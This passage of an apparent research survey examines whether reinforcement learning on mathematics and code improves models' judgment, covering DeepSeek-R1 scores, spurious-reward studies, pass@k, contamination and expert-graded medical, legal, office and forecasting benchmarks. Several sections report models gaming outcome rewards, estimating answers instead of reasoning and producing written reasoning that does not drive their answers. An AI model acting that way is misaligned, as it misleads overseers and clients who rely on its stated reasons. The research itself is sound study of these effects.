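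The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the scores at each stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
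| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 comes closest to isolating RL on reasoning problems. It raised the AIME score by 15 points and AlpacaEval by 5.7, but lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. The last step raised AIME by less than two points, but AlpacaEval by 25.5 and Arena-Hard by 16.7.

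That last step also included more reasoning problems, and there are no published scores from just before the general requests were added. The preference rewards are still the more likely cause, since RL on reasoning problems had improved conversation so little two steps earlier. Some of the rise may also come from closer agreement with the grader's preferences. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

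R1-Zero's low conversation scores probably exaggerate its weakness. The judge saw only the summary that follows the reasoning, and R1-Zero's summaries gave just the final answer. Training on a few thousand readable solutions doubled the AlpacaEval score in Dev1, which suggests that much of the problem was presentation.

DeepSeek's R1 scores 87.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 70.0 for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary conversational model built from the same base. This gain is hard to credit to mathematics and code because R1's RL data also covered other subjects. General requests made up 66,000 of the roughly 146,000 prompts, and the checkable questions included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, some of them on health and medicine.

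### Gains from random rewards

Even if we could rule out all the other training as the cause, a gain after practice on mathematics might not come from anything the model learned from the mathematics, because almost any practice might have brought out the same ability.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with increasingly useless rewards. The model scored 49.4 on MATH500 before training.

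| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the normal gain. Part of the explanation is that the model already wrote Python code as part of its working in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with useless rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

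The habit of using code can't explain the whole gain from random rewards. If the model had used code in every answer and been as accurate as its code answers were before, it would have scored 60.9. That gain of 11.5 points is about half of what random rewards achieved. Some of the rest may come from presenting answers properly, since rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box raised its score by 13.8 points.

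Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace this effect to the training algorithm's limit on how far an update can change a word's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current probability. A word at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, while a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and the model drifts toward what it already did most.

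The same rewards usually failed on models from other families. OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and useless rewards often made Llama models worse. Many of the controlled experiments on transfer use Qwen models, so if a Qwen model improves at science after practising mathematics, the researchers should check that it doesn't improve just as much with random rewards. Jiang and colleagues ran that check in their experiment on open-ended work, and random rewards helped very little.

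### Counting what the base model can already do

Another way to look for elicitation is to give the base model many chances. Researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A 80% of the time but never solves B.

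| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that, on every mathematics test it used, trained models solved far more problems than their base models on the first try but fewer once both had enough attempts. On one test, a 32B base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Some stronger released models led by nearly 30 points on the first try and still fell behind with more attempts.

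The base model may have guessed some answers correctly, since it had hundreds of attempts and AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. To check for this, the researchers read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had a valid solution for five of the six problems that could be judged clearly. Luck explains little of the base model's success on these problems, although the AIME sample is tiny.

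Later work shows this ceiling isn't fixed. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a 7B Qwen model to choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. Each problem had exactly one best schedule. With 256 attempts, the base model found it for about 14% of the test problems, and the trained model found it for 64%. The base model wasn't producing most of the trained model's solutions at any practical number of attempts.

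The difficulty of the practice problems also seems to matter. Nguyen and colleagues trained copies of a 3B Qwen model on easy problems, hard problems or all of them, and gave each copy 128 attempts at three mathematics tests.

| Practice problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |

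Training on hard problems barely changed the totals because losses on easier problems offset the gains on harder ones. Among problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the number solved rose steadily as this training continued. The base model would have solved a few of them on a second set of attempts, but training on all the problems raised the number much less.

Nguyen and colleagues use this to reconcile the conflicting studies. On familiar mathematics, the base model can already solve most problems, so forgetting hides whatever RL adds. On unfamiliar tasks, the model has little to forget, so the gains are visible. They cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study in which long training extended what a model could solve on tasks where it had started weak.

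For judgment tasks, the first attempt matters much more than the 256th, since no verifier can pick out the best attempt. Bringing out an ability the model rarely used would therefore be valuable, but it wouldn't show that mathematics was the right way to bring it out.

### Test questions the model has already read

Test questions and their solutions often end up on the web, where companies collect text for pretraining. A model trained on a question may have memorized the answer, and RL could make it reproduce that answer more reliably. This problem, which researchers call contamination, would raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

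Contamination is one proposed explanation for the gains from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random and deliberately reversed rewards and argued that contamination makes RL results on popular tests unreliable. Shao and colleagues' own figures give this some support. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are too recent for the model to have read, the useless and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Each exam has only 30 problems, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

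*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. For these tests, the researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. But some of those questions may be ones the model had learned to solve, since learning would produce the same change.

Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards using datasets that aren't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. It describes the rewards' main effect as changing how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words, which can happen even if the model hasn't seen the answers.

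Companies try to remove test questions from their training data, with limited success. DeepSeek deleted any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this method can't catch paraphrases, so tests from before 2024 may still be contaminated.

The best protection against a model having seen the test questions is a test newer than its training data. China's 2024 national high-school mathematics olympiad took place after the training data for DeepSeek's base model ends. DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2 on it and R1 scored 78.8, so R1's improvement in mathematics is mostly real. New tests of judgment are harder to produce. Mathematics contests come out every year with answer keys, but a new set of legal memo tasks needs lawyers to write the tasks and grade the results.

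### Code in pretraining

Models also differ in their pretraining data. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) studied how including code in pretraining affects a model's other abilities. Such research concerns pretraining rather than RL, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that training on code improves reasoning in general. Pretraining exposes a model to programs that people wrote, along with the comments and discussions around them, whereas RL trains it to write its own programs. Either kind of training could easily improve a model's work on contracts without the other doing so.

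Pretraining also influences what RL can achieve. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason in Python before Shao and colleagues trained it, and Cheng and colleagues suggested that practice in other subjects helps a model most in the subjects it has read most about. If a company changes its pretraining text and its reasoning training in the same release, the release shows only their combined effect. A model that has read more contracts may also get more out of its mathematics practice, in which case the gain can't be divided neatly between the two.

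Even a base model may have learned from other companies' finished models. DeepSeek found that some web pages in its base model's pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The text ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so the answers would have come from earlier models. But those models could already explain their steps, and R1-Zero, which was trained from the base model, may have started with some of that skill.

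### Higher scores without better reasoning

The optimistic argument for transfer assumes that practice on mathematics improves a model's reasoning, which then helps elsewhere. A higher score doesn't guarantee that the reasoning has improved.

In Alam and Rastogi's second task, the model is given a list of numbers and has to find the longest sequence that increases from left to right. It can skip numbers, so for the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the answer is 335, 452, 606, with a length of three. When the reward depended only on the length, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave just the answer. The answer it gave most often across repeated attempts was right more often than before training, but the model was still poor at finding the numbers in the sequence.

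The language model had apparently learned to estimate. In a statistical model, simple features of each list, such as its length and how often the numbers went up, explained none of the variation in the language model's answers before training and 74% of it afterwards. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the language model had got better at the task.

When training rewarded the exact sequence, the majority answer matched the correct sequence in about 42% of test problems, compared with about 8% under the weaker training. On the scheduling task, the same change raised the figure from 34% to 72%, but the models' working was still often wrong. They often began by sorting the activities by finishing time, which is the right first step, but got the whole list in order only about 2% of the time, so they seem mostly not to have relied on the list to choose a schedule.

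Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for this problem across 40 kinds of puzzle, using a 3B Qwen model and two measures:

- Causal importance. The researchers cut the model's reasoning short at different points, made it answer at once, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If it hardly changed, the model had effectively decided before it started reasoning.
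- Sufficiency. They removed the answer from the written reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini work out the answer from what was left, with and without the original question. If the two results matched, the reasoning was clear enough to stand by itself.

RL with a reward for correct answers lowered the causal importance of the model's written reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, worked about as well as training it with reasoning. On tasks where at least one measure was high, training with reasoning led to accuracy about 18 points higher.

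Both measures of reasoning quality, causal importance and sufficiency, reliably rose on tasks where accuracy had gone up by more than 50 points. Fine-tuning on a few worked explanations before RL also helped on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. With 64 explanations from a stronger model, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of under 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward improved both, without lowering accuracy or requiring any worked explanations.

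These fixes matter for judgment because a client needs to be able to check the reasons for advice. They also suggest that training must reward or demonstrate sound reasoning directly, even on puzzles with an answer key.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that RL did not make arithmetic mistakes easier to detect from the internal activity of a 1B OLMo model. They planted mistakes in the model's working and trained simple classifiers to detect them in 13 versions saved during RL. The probability that a classifier gave a faulty example a higher error score than a sound one stayed between about 0.80 and 0.84 from the first version to the last, where 0.5 would be guessing.

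The same method distinguished early versions from late ones with a score of 0.93 when applied to the final answer, but did little better than chance when applied to the reasoning steps. The researchers conclude that RL changed the answers the model gave but not its reasoning.

That conclusion is stronger than this experiment supports. The model's first-try accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The earliest version examined had already had 200 steps of RL, so the experiment could not detect any change before then. The paper also says that the share of problems solved in 256 attempts, which rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, proves the knowledge was there from the start. But that rise is only three problems out of 128, and solving more problems does not show that nothing new appeared. The result is a reason to doubt that RL always deepens a model's reasoning,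 but it is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger with far bigger gains.

### The missing comparison

To find out what mathematics and code contribute to a frontier model's judgment, a company would have to train at least two versions from the same base model. Both would get the same examples of writing and conversation and the same preference rewards, but only one would also be trained on mathematics and code problems.

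| | No training in writing or conversation | Training in writing and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No mathematics or code practice | Base model | The missing version |
| Mathematics and code practice | Similar to R1-Zero | Similar to R1 |

The effect on judgment is the difference between the two versions in the right-hand column. DeepSeek-V3 is the closest model to the missing version, but its conversational training differed from R1's, so a difference in judgment between R1 and V3 could come from that instead of from training in mathematics and code.

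Comparing a version trained on mathematics with one that wasn't wouldn't quite be enough, because the first would also have had more training overall. A third version could be trained for the same computing time on other subjects with checkable answers, and a fourth on mathematics with random rewards. Experts would then grade each version's answers, without knowing which version produced them, on tasks written after the training data ends. Each version would also need more than one training run, since differences between runs can be as large as the effects being measured.

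A well-funded university could attempt a version of this experiment at the scale of early 2025, so cost is not the main obstacle. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of everything after pretraining at about $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together, and its base model is public. The university couldn't reproduce R1's training exactly, because DeepSeek released only samples of the data.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models of 2026 but don't release the base models, the intermediate versions or the full list of training data. Outsiders therefore can't train a version without the mathematics to compare with the released one, though the companies can. Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment with good conduct at OpenAI was a comparison of this kind, but both of their models kept nearly all of the usual training.

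## Released models on expert-graded legal, medical and office work

Doctors, lawyers and other experts have graded released models on professional work. Their grades can show how much the models improved, and whether they got better at spotting a problem, deciding what to do about it or fitting the advice to the person who asked. Companies don't disclose their full training mixtures, so we can't tell from the grades which training caused an improvement.

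### Diagnosis and treatment

Medicine has the most detailed comparison of reasoning and ordinary models. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview several sets of cases that other researchers had given to GPT-4 and, in most instances, to physicians. Physicians graded the answers.

| Task | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Physicians |
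|---|---|---|---|
| Name the right diagnosis or a very close one (70 published cases) | 73% | 89% | – |
| Write up the reasoning perfectly (80 write-ups) | 59% | 98% | 35% |
| Diagnose unpublished cases (6 cases, median score) | 92% | 97% | 74% |
| Decide what to do next (5 cases, median score) | 42% | 86% | 34% |

Deciding what to do next is the closest of these tasks to a test of judgment, and it shows the largest gain. The researchers estimate the improvement over GPT-4 at 41.6 percentage points, with a range of 22.9 to 60.4, which is wide because there were only five cases. The scores for GPT-4 and the physicians came from an earlier study, so different graders may have applied the rubric differently. o1-preview may also have earned points simply by writing longer lists.

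o1-preview made almost no progress on a more mathematical task, estimating how likely a patient is to have a disease before and after a test. The calculation uses odds:

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{positive if ill})}{P(\text{positive if healthy})}$$

On five primary-care cases, o1-preview's estimates of the chance of disease were about as accurate as GPT-4's, except for one heart test on which o1-preview did better. If practice at mathematics improved clinical reasoning in general, we would most expect to see it here, because revising such an estimate after a test result takes arithmetic. Suppose 10% of similar patients have the disease, and the test is positive in 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. The odds before the test are 1 to 9, and a positive result multiplies them by 9, so the patient now has a 50% chance of being ill.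 But the arithmetic is easy, and mathematics problems don't teach how common a disease is or how reliable a test is.

Brodeur and colleagues also compared the finished o1 with GPT-4o, an ordinary model released closer to it in time, on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Two physicians graded the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing their source. o1 did better than GPT-4o overall. When patients first arrived, o1 had the right diagnosis or a very close one in 66% of cases, compared with 54% and 48% for two experienced physicians. By the time of admission to the hospital, when more information was available, the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 80% and the physicians at 76% and 68%.

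This is good evidence that o1 was better at diagnosis, though the improvement could have come from training on medical text or questions. Diagnosis is also only part of the job. The researchers point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs care first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient.

Models can get better at medical advice without any reasoning training. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, for GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 nano, a small 2025 model, outscored the older and much larger GPT-4o at a twenty-fifth of the cost. If a reasoning model beats GPT-4o on HealthBench, part of its lead may therefore come from whatever improved GPT-4.1 nano.

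### The model and the system around it

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult references. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

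*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, describes the test, which turns 304 of the journal's cases into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with little information, chooses which questions to ask and which medical tests to order, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. Each case has a known diagnosis, so the final answer can be checked. Choosing tests and deciding when to stop require more judgment. The researchers also estimated what the tests would cost.

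MAI-DxO is a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. In the 2025 paper, the panel raised the accuracy of models from various companies by an average of 11 percentage points. The lead over physicians on the hard cases in 2026 was 47 points, so the underlying model probably accounts for most of that lead. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) likewise reports that results depended heavily on the model and that the panel added little on emergency cases.

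The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Specialists or whole teams normally handle cases as hard as the journal's, Ifeng notes, but none took part. The physicians scored only 22% when they had no references, the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports. The study therefore shows that a panel of AI agents beats a generalist working alone on a simulated patient. Microsoft plans to test the system at a Boston hospital.

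### Legal work

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomized trial in which senior law students did six legal tasks with o1-preview, with Vincent AI, or with no AI. There were 127 students, according to the dataset site Empirical Economics of AI. Vincent AI uses retrieval, meaning it looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them.

o1-preview and Vincent AI both significantly improved the quality of the students' work, and they raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. They were especially useful for complex tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint. o1-preview made the students' analysis deeper, while Vincent AI had the advantage of not leading them to include more hallucinations, such as invented cases. Schwarcz and colleagues expect that combining the two approaches would work even better. Depth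 of analysis and reliable sources seem to be separate problems, since a model can't deduce whether a court case exists.

The researchers contrast these gains in quality with earlier studies of GPT-4, in which AI made students faster without making their work much better. But the trial had no group using an ordinary model, so some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks or students, or from o1-preview being newer. The grades are also for work that a student and a model did together. One of the researchers argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that this is the right test, because what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform lawyers without it. That test is sensible for a law firm but less useful for measuring transfer, since the student may have supplied judgment that the model lacked.

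Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested models working alone. They had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions about law and finance, based on their own work and on what clients ask them. Each question came with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to +10. A model's score on a question is the total weight of the criteria its answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Here is an invented rubric for a tenant whose landlord wants her out:

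| Criterion | Weight | Present in the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| States the notice period that applies | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that the landlord may have waived the breach | +8 | No |
| Suggests what to write to the landlord | +5 | Yes |
| Advises her to stop paying rent | −7 | Yes |

The score is (10 + 5 − 7) / (10 + 8 + 5), or 0.35. The best model scored 0.50 on all the legal questions and 0.37 on the hardest half. An answer can contain mostly good advice and still score that low because of one bad mistake, so 0.37 doesn't mean that 37% of the advice was sound. Akyürek and colleagues also chose the hard questions by how badly the tested models did on them, which partly explains the low scores on that half.

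Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, graded whether each answer met each criterion. Its agreement with the experts was about 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, almost the same as the experts' agreement with each other (0.59). Lawyers often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, even though the criteria were supposed to be objective.

PRBench doesn't include a matched pair of reasoning and ordinary models, but it shows how much two reasoning models can differ. On criteria about international corporate tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. Both had a great deal of reasoning training, so a general improvement in reasoning can't explain the gap. GPT-5 probably knew more tax law. Web search raised o3's score on the hard legal questions from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26, because some models relied too much on what they found instead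 of writing a coherent answer.

### Following the rule and judging well

A rubric depends on experts knowing what a good answer contains. Judges often have to choose between applying a rule strictly and taking account of the particular case. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, consider this tension crucial as courts begin to use AI. When judges face this choice, it may be unclear which decision deserves the higher grade.

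In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o with a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Other researchers had already given the case to American federal judges and law students. Its versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The students had decided in much the same way, while the professional judges had done the opposite and responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that it is a "formalist judge", one who decides strictly by the legal rules.

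GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, so its formalism can't come from long practice on mathematics problems with one right answer. Such practice might make a model more formalist, but this experiment doesn't test that. It is also unclear whether formalism is a fault. According to a *Washington Post* column quoted by UChicago Law's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their "superior wisdom". A trainer would have to decide which it was before rewarding a model for good judging.

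### Office work

For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average and produce finished work such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The table shows how often they preferred the model's work.

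| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Speed-up with review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

The last column supposes that an expert has the model try the task once, reviews the result, and does the whole job again if it isn't good enough. If the model takes time $M$, the review takes $R$, the job takes an expert $H$, and the model's work is good enough with probability $w$, the average time is

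$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

The average job took 404 minutes and the average review took 109. GPT-5 worked for about 4.5 minutes, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. With GPT-4o the total is 464 minutes, longer than doing the job without AI. Using the model saves time only if $w$ is above about 28%. The three reasoning models exceeded that level, but GPT-4o fell far below it.

The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 is large, but o3 is also a newer model, and it may have made better use of the web search and code-running tools that OpenAI gave all its models. Both o3 and GPT-5 did better with more reasoning effort, so written reasoning helps with office work, regardless of which training made it useful.

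One experiment suggests that habits learned on checkable problems, such as rechecking algebra, don't carry over automatically to office work. GPT-5 often delivered files with obvious defects: more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. It could have caught these by looking at the pages as images, but it did so only 15% of the time. When the researchers told it to check its work thoroughly, the rate rose to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and experts preferred its work five percentage points more often. The habit was easy to bring out with a prompt, which fits the elicitation view, but GPT-5 rarely checked its pages this way unless told to.

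The win rates also partly reflect layout. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, matching or beating the professional on 47.6% of tasks, and stood out for the look of its documents, while GPT-5 was notable for accuracy. A second group of graders reviewed the GPT-5 work that experts had rejected. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and thought 23% was better than the professional's. Most of the rest was usable but weaker.

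The most recent GDPval scores use a different scale. GDPval-AA rates models with Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. CodingFleet's *claude fable 5 complete review* lists 1932 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 1890 for the next-highest model. With that 42-point lead, Fable 5 would be expected to win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Without a rating for the professionals' own work, nobody can convert these ratings into a win rate against people, so they can't be added to the table above.

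### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on longer jobs. It uses 240 finished projects, bought mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken people 29 hours on average. The agents received the original briefs and files, and three human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

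In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or 6. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, or about 99, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at 20.8%.

Much of this work requires technical skill more than weighing considerations. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the agents' submissions in 2025 were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. An agent could stop making these mistakes, and succeed on far more projects, without improving its judgment. Results also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through typed commands and two when it used a graphical interface.

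Anthropic's figures don't show that any single skill caused the rise in completed projects. Fable 5.2 completed more than twice the share that its predecessor, Fable 5.1, did (17.9%), but it also improved greatly at both coding and reading charts. Claude Opus 5.5 came within four points of Fable 5.2 on a coding test, and GPT-6 Astra came within three points on chart reading, yet each completed only about half as many projects as Fable 5.2.

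The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in 2025, but this is weak evidence that the grading was reliable, because almost every submission failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the submissions would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will be a better test of the grading now that many submissions are good enough that evaluators could disagree about them.

Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics but gave them up because a design could satisfy every criterion and still look unprofessional. Anthropic's table contains a similar case, in which a rubric mostly failed to capture the difference between two models. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same rubric score, 61.8% and 61.2%. But their Elo ratings were 1611 and 1800, which means that Opus 5.5 should win about three out of four direct comparisons.

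### Spotting problems, weighing them and knowing the client

Most of these evaluations test a model at a single point in time, so they are better at showing which parts of professional work models still do badly than which they have improved at. Models do seem to have become much better at spotting problems. o1-preview listed the right diagnosis more often than GPT-4 did, and it deepened the law students' analysis. But it wasn't significantly better than GPT-4 or physicians at listing the dangerous conditions a doctor must not miss, perhaps because it already found a median of 92% of them.

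The evidence on weighing is less consistent. o1-preview's scores for deciding on treatment doubled, but its probability estimates hardly changed. In PRBench, the leading models did relatively well at following instructions and suggesting practical next steps. They did worse at making correct legal or financial judgments and at explaining them so that another professional could check them.

Models trained to write out their reasoning are poor at showing it to a client, perhaps because the client usually doesn't ask for it. When Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview to justify its diagnoses, physicians gave full marks to 78 of 80 write-ups. PRBench's questions, however, usually come from someone who just wants advice. The model's long working helps it reach an answer, but a reward for the final answer doesn't teach it to include the important parts of that working in its reply.

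The models' clearest weakness is finding out what the client needs. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval tasks to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and what the finished product should look like. GPT-5 did worse on these versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations with grading criteria from 262 physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that average HealthBench scores doubled within a year, but that models still didn't reliably ask for missing information or respond properly to emergencies.

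Mathematics problems normally contain everything needed to solve them, so training on thousands of them does little to teach a model to ask questions. Song and colleagues saw a related effect in their mathematics-trained models, which made up missing conditions instead of pointing out that they were missing. The office evaluations don't test this skill much, because GDPval's standard tasks spell out the full context and the Remote Labor Index leaves out any project that requires talking to the client. A model could do very well on both without learning to ask questions of a tenant who doesn't know which of her letters matters.

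## Released models forecasting real events

Forecasts can be scored against what happens, whereas lawyers' grades for a model's memo partly reflect their opinions. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that an appeals court will overturn a ruling next month. The court's decision determines how the forecast scores, and the model can't have memorized that decision because nobody knows it yet. Choosing the number still takes judgment, because the model has to weigh a remark at the hearing against the judges' records and the fact that most appeals fail.

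Forecasting is a reliable test of judgment only if the event happens after the model's training data ends and the model can't look up the outcome. It also tests only part of judgment. A lawyer who correctly estimates a tenant's chance of winning at 70% still has to advise her on whether to sue.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. Over several forecasts, it is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$ (1 or 0):

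$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions. They all expect the same five events to happen and the other five not to, and they are right about four of the five in each group. They differ only in how close their probabilities are to 0% or 100%.

| Forecaster | Score on each of 8 correct calls | Score on each of 2 misses | Brier score |
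|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (95% or 5%) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.183 |
| Cautious (70% or 30%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.170 |
| In between (80% or 20%) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 |

Compared with the cautious forecaster, the bold one lost more on its two misses than it gained on its eight correct calls. With only one miss, the bold forecaster would have had the better score, 0.093 against 0.130.

The score combines calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to events that will happen and events that won't. To separate them, group the forecasts by stated probability. If group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts of $p_k$, its events happen at a rate of $\bar{o}_k$, and the rate across all questions is $\bar{o}$, then

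$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

The last term depends only on the questions and is 0.25 here. All three forecasters sorted the events equally well, so each has a discrimination of 0.09. Their scores differ only because of their miscalibration, which is 0.0225, 0.01 and zero. Someone who said 50% every time would also have been perfectly calibrated, since half the events happened, but would have had zero discrimination.

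Miscalibration is often easy to fix. Platt scaling fits a curve to a forecaster's past record and uses it to adjust new forecasts, without new information about the events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that this improved AI systems' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Better discrimination is stronger evidence of better judgment than better calibration is, because it requires more knowledge or a better reading of the evidence.

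### Models, the public and expert forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past tournaments. Its dataset questions are about series such as stock prices and economic statistics. Its market questions come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events.

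*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 the median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. Superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5.

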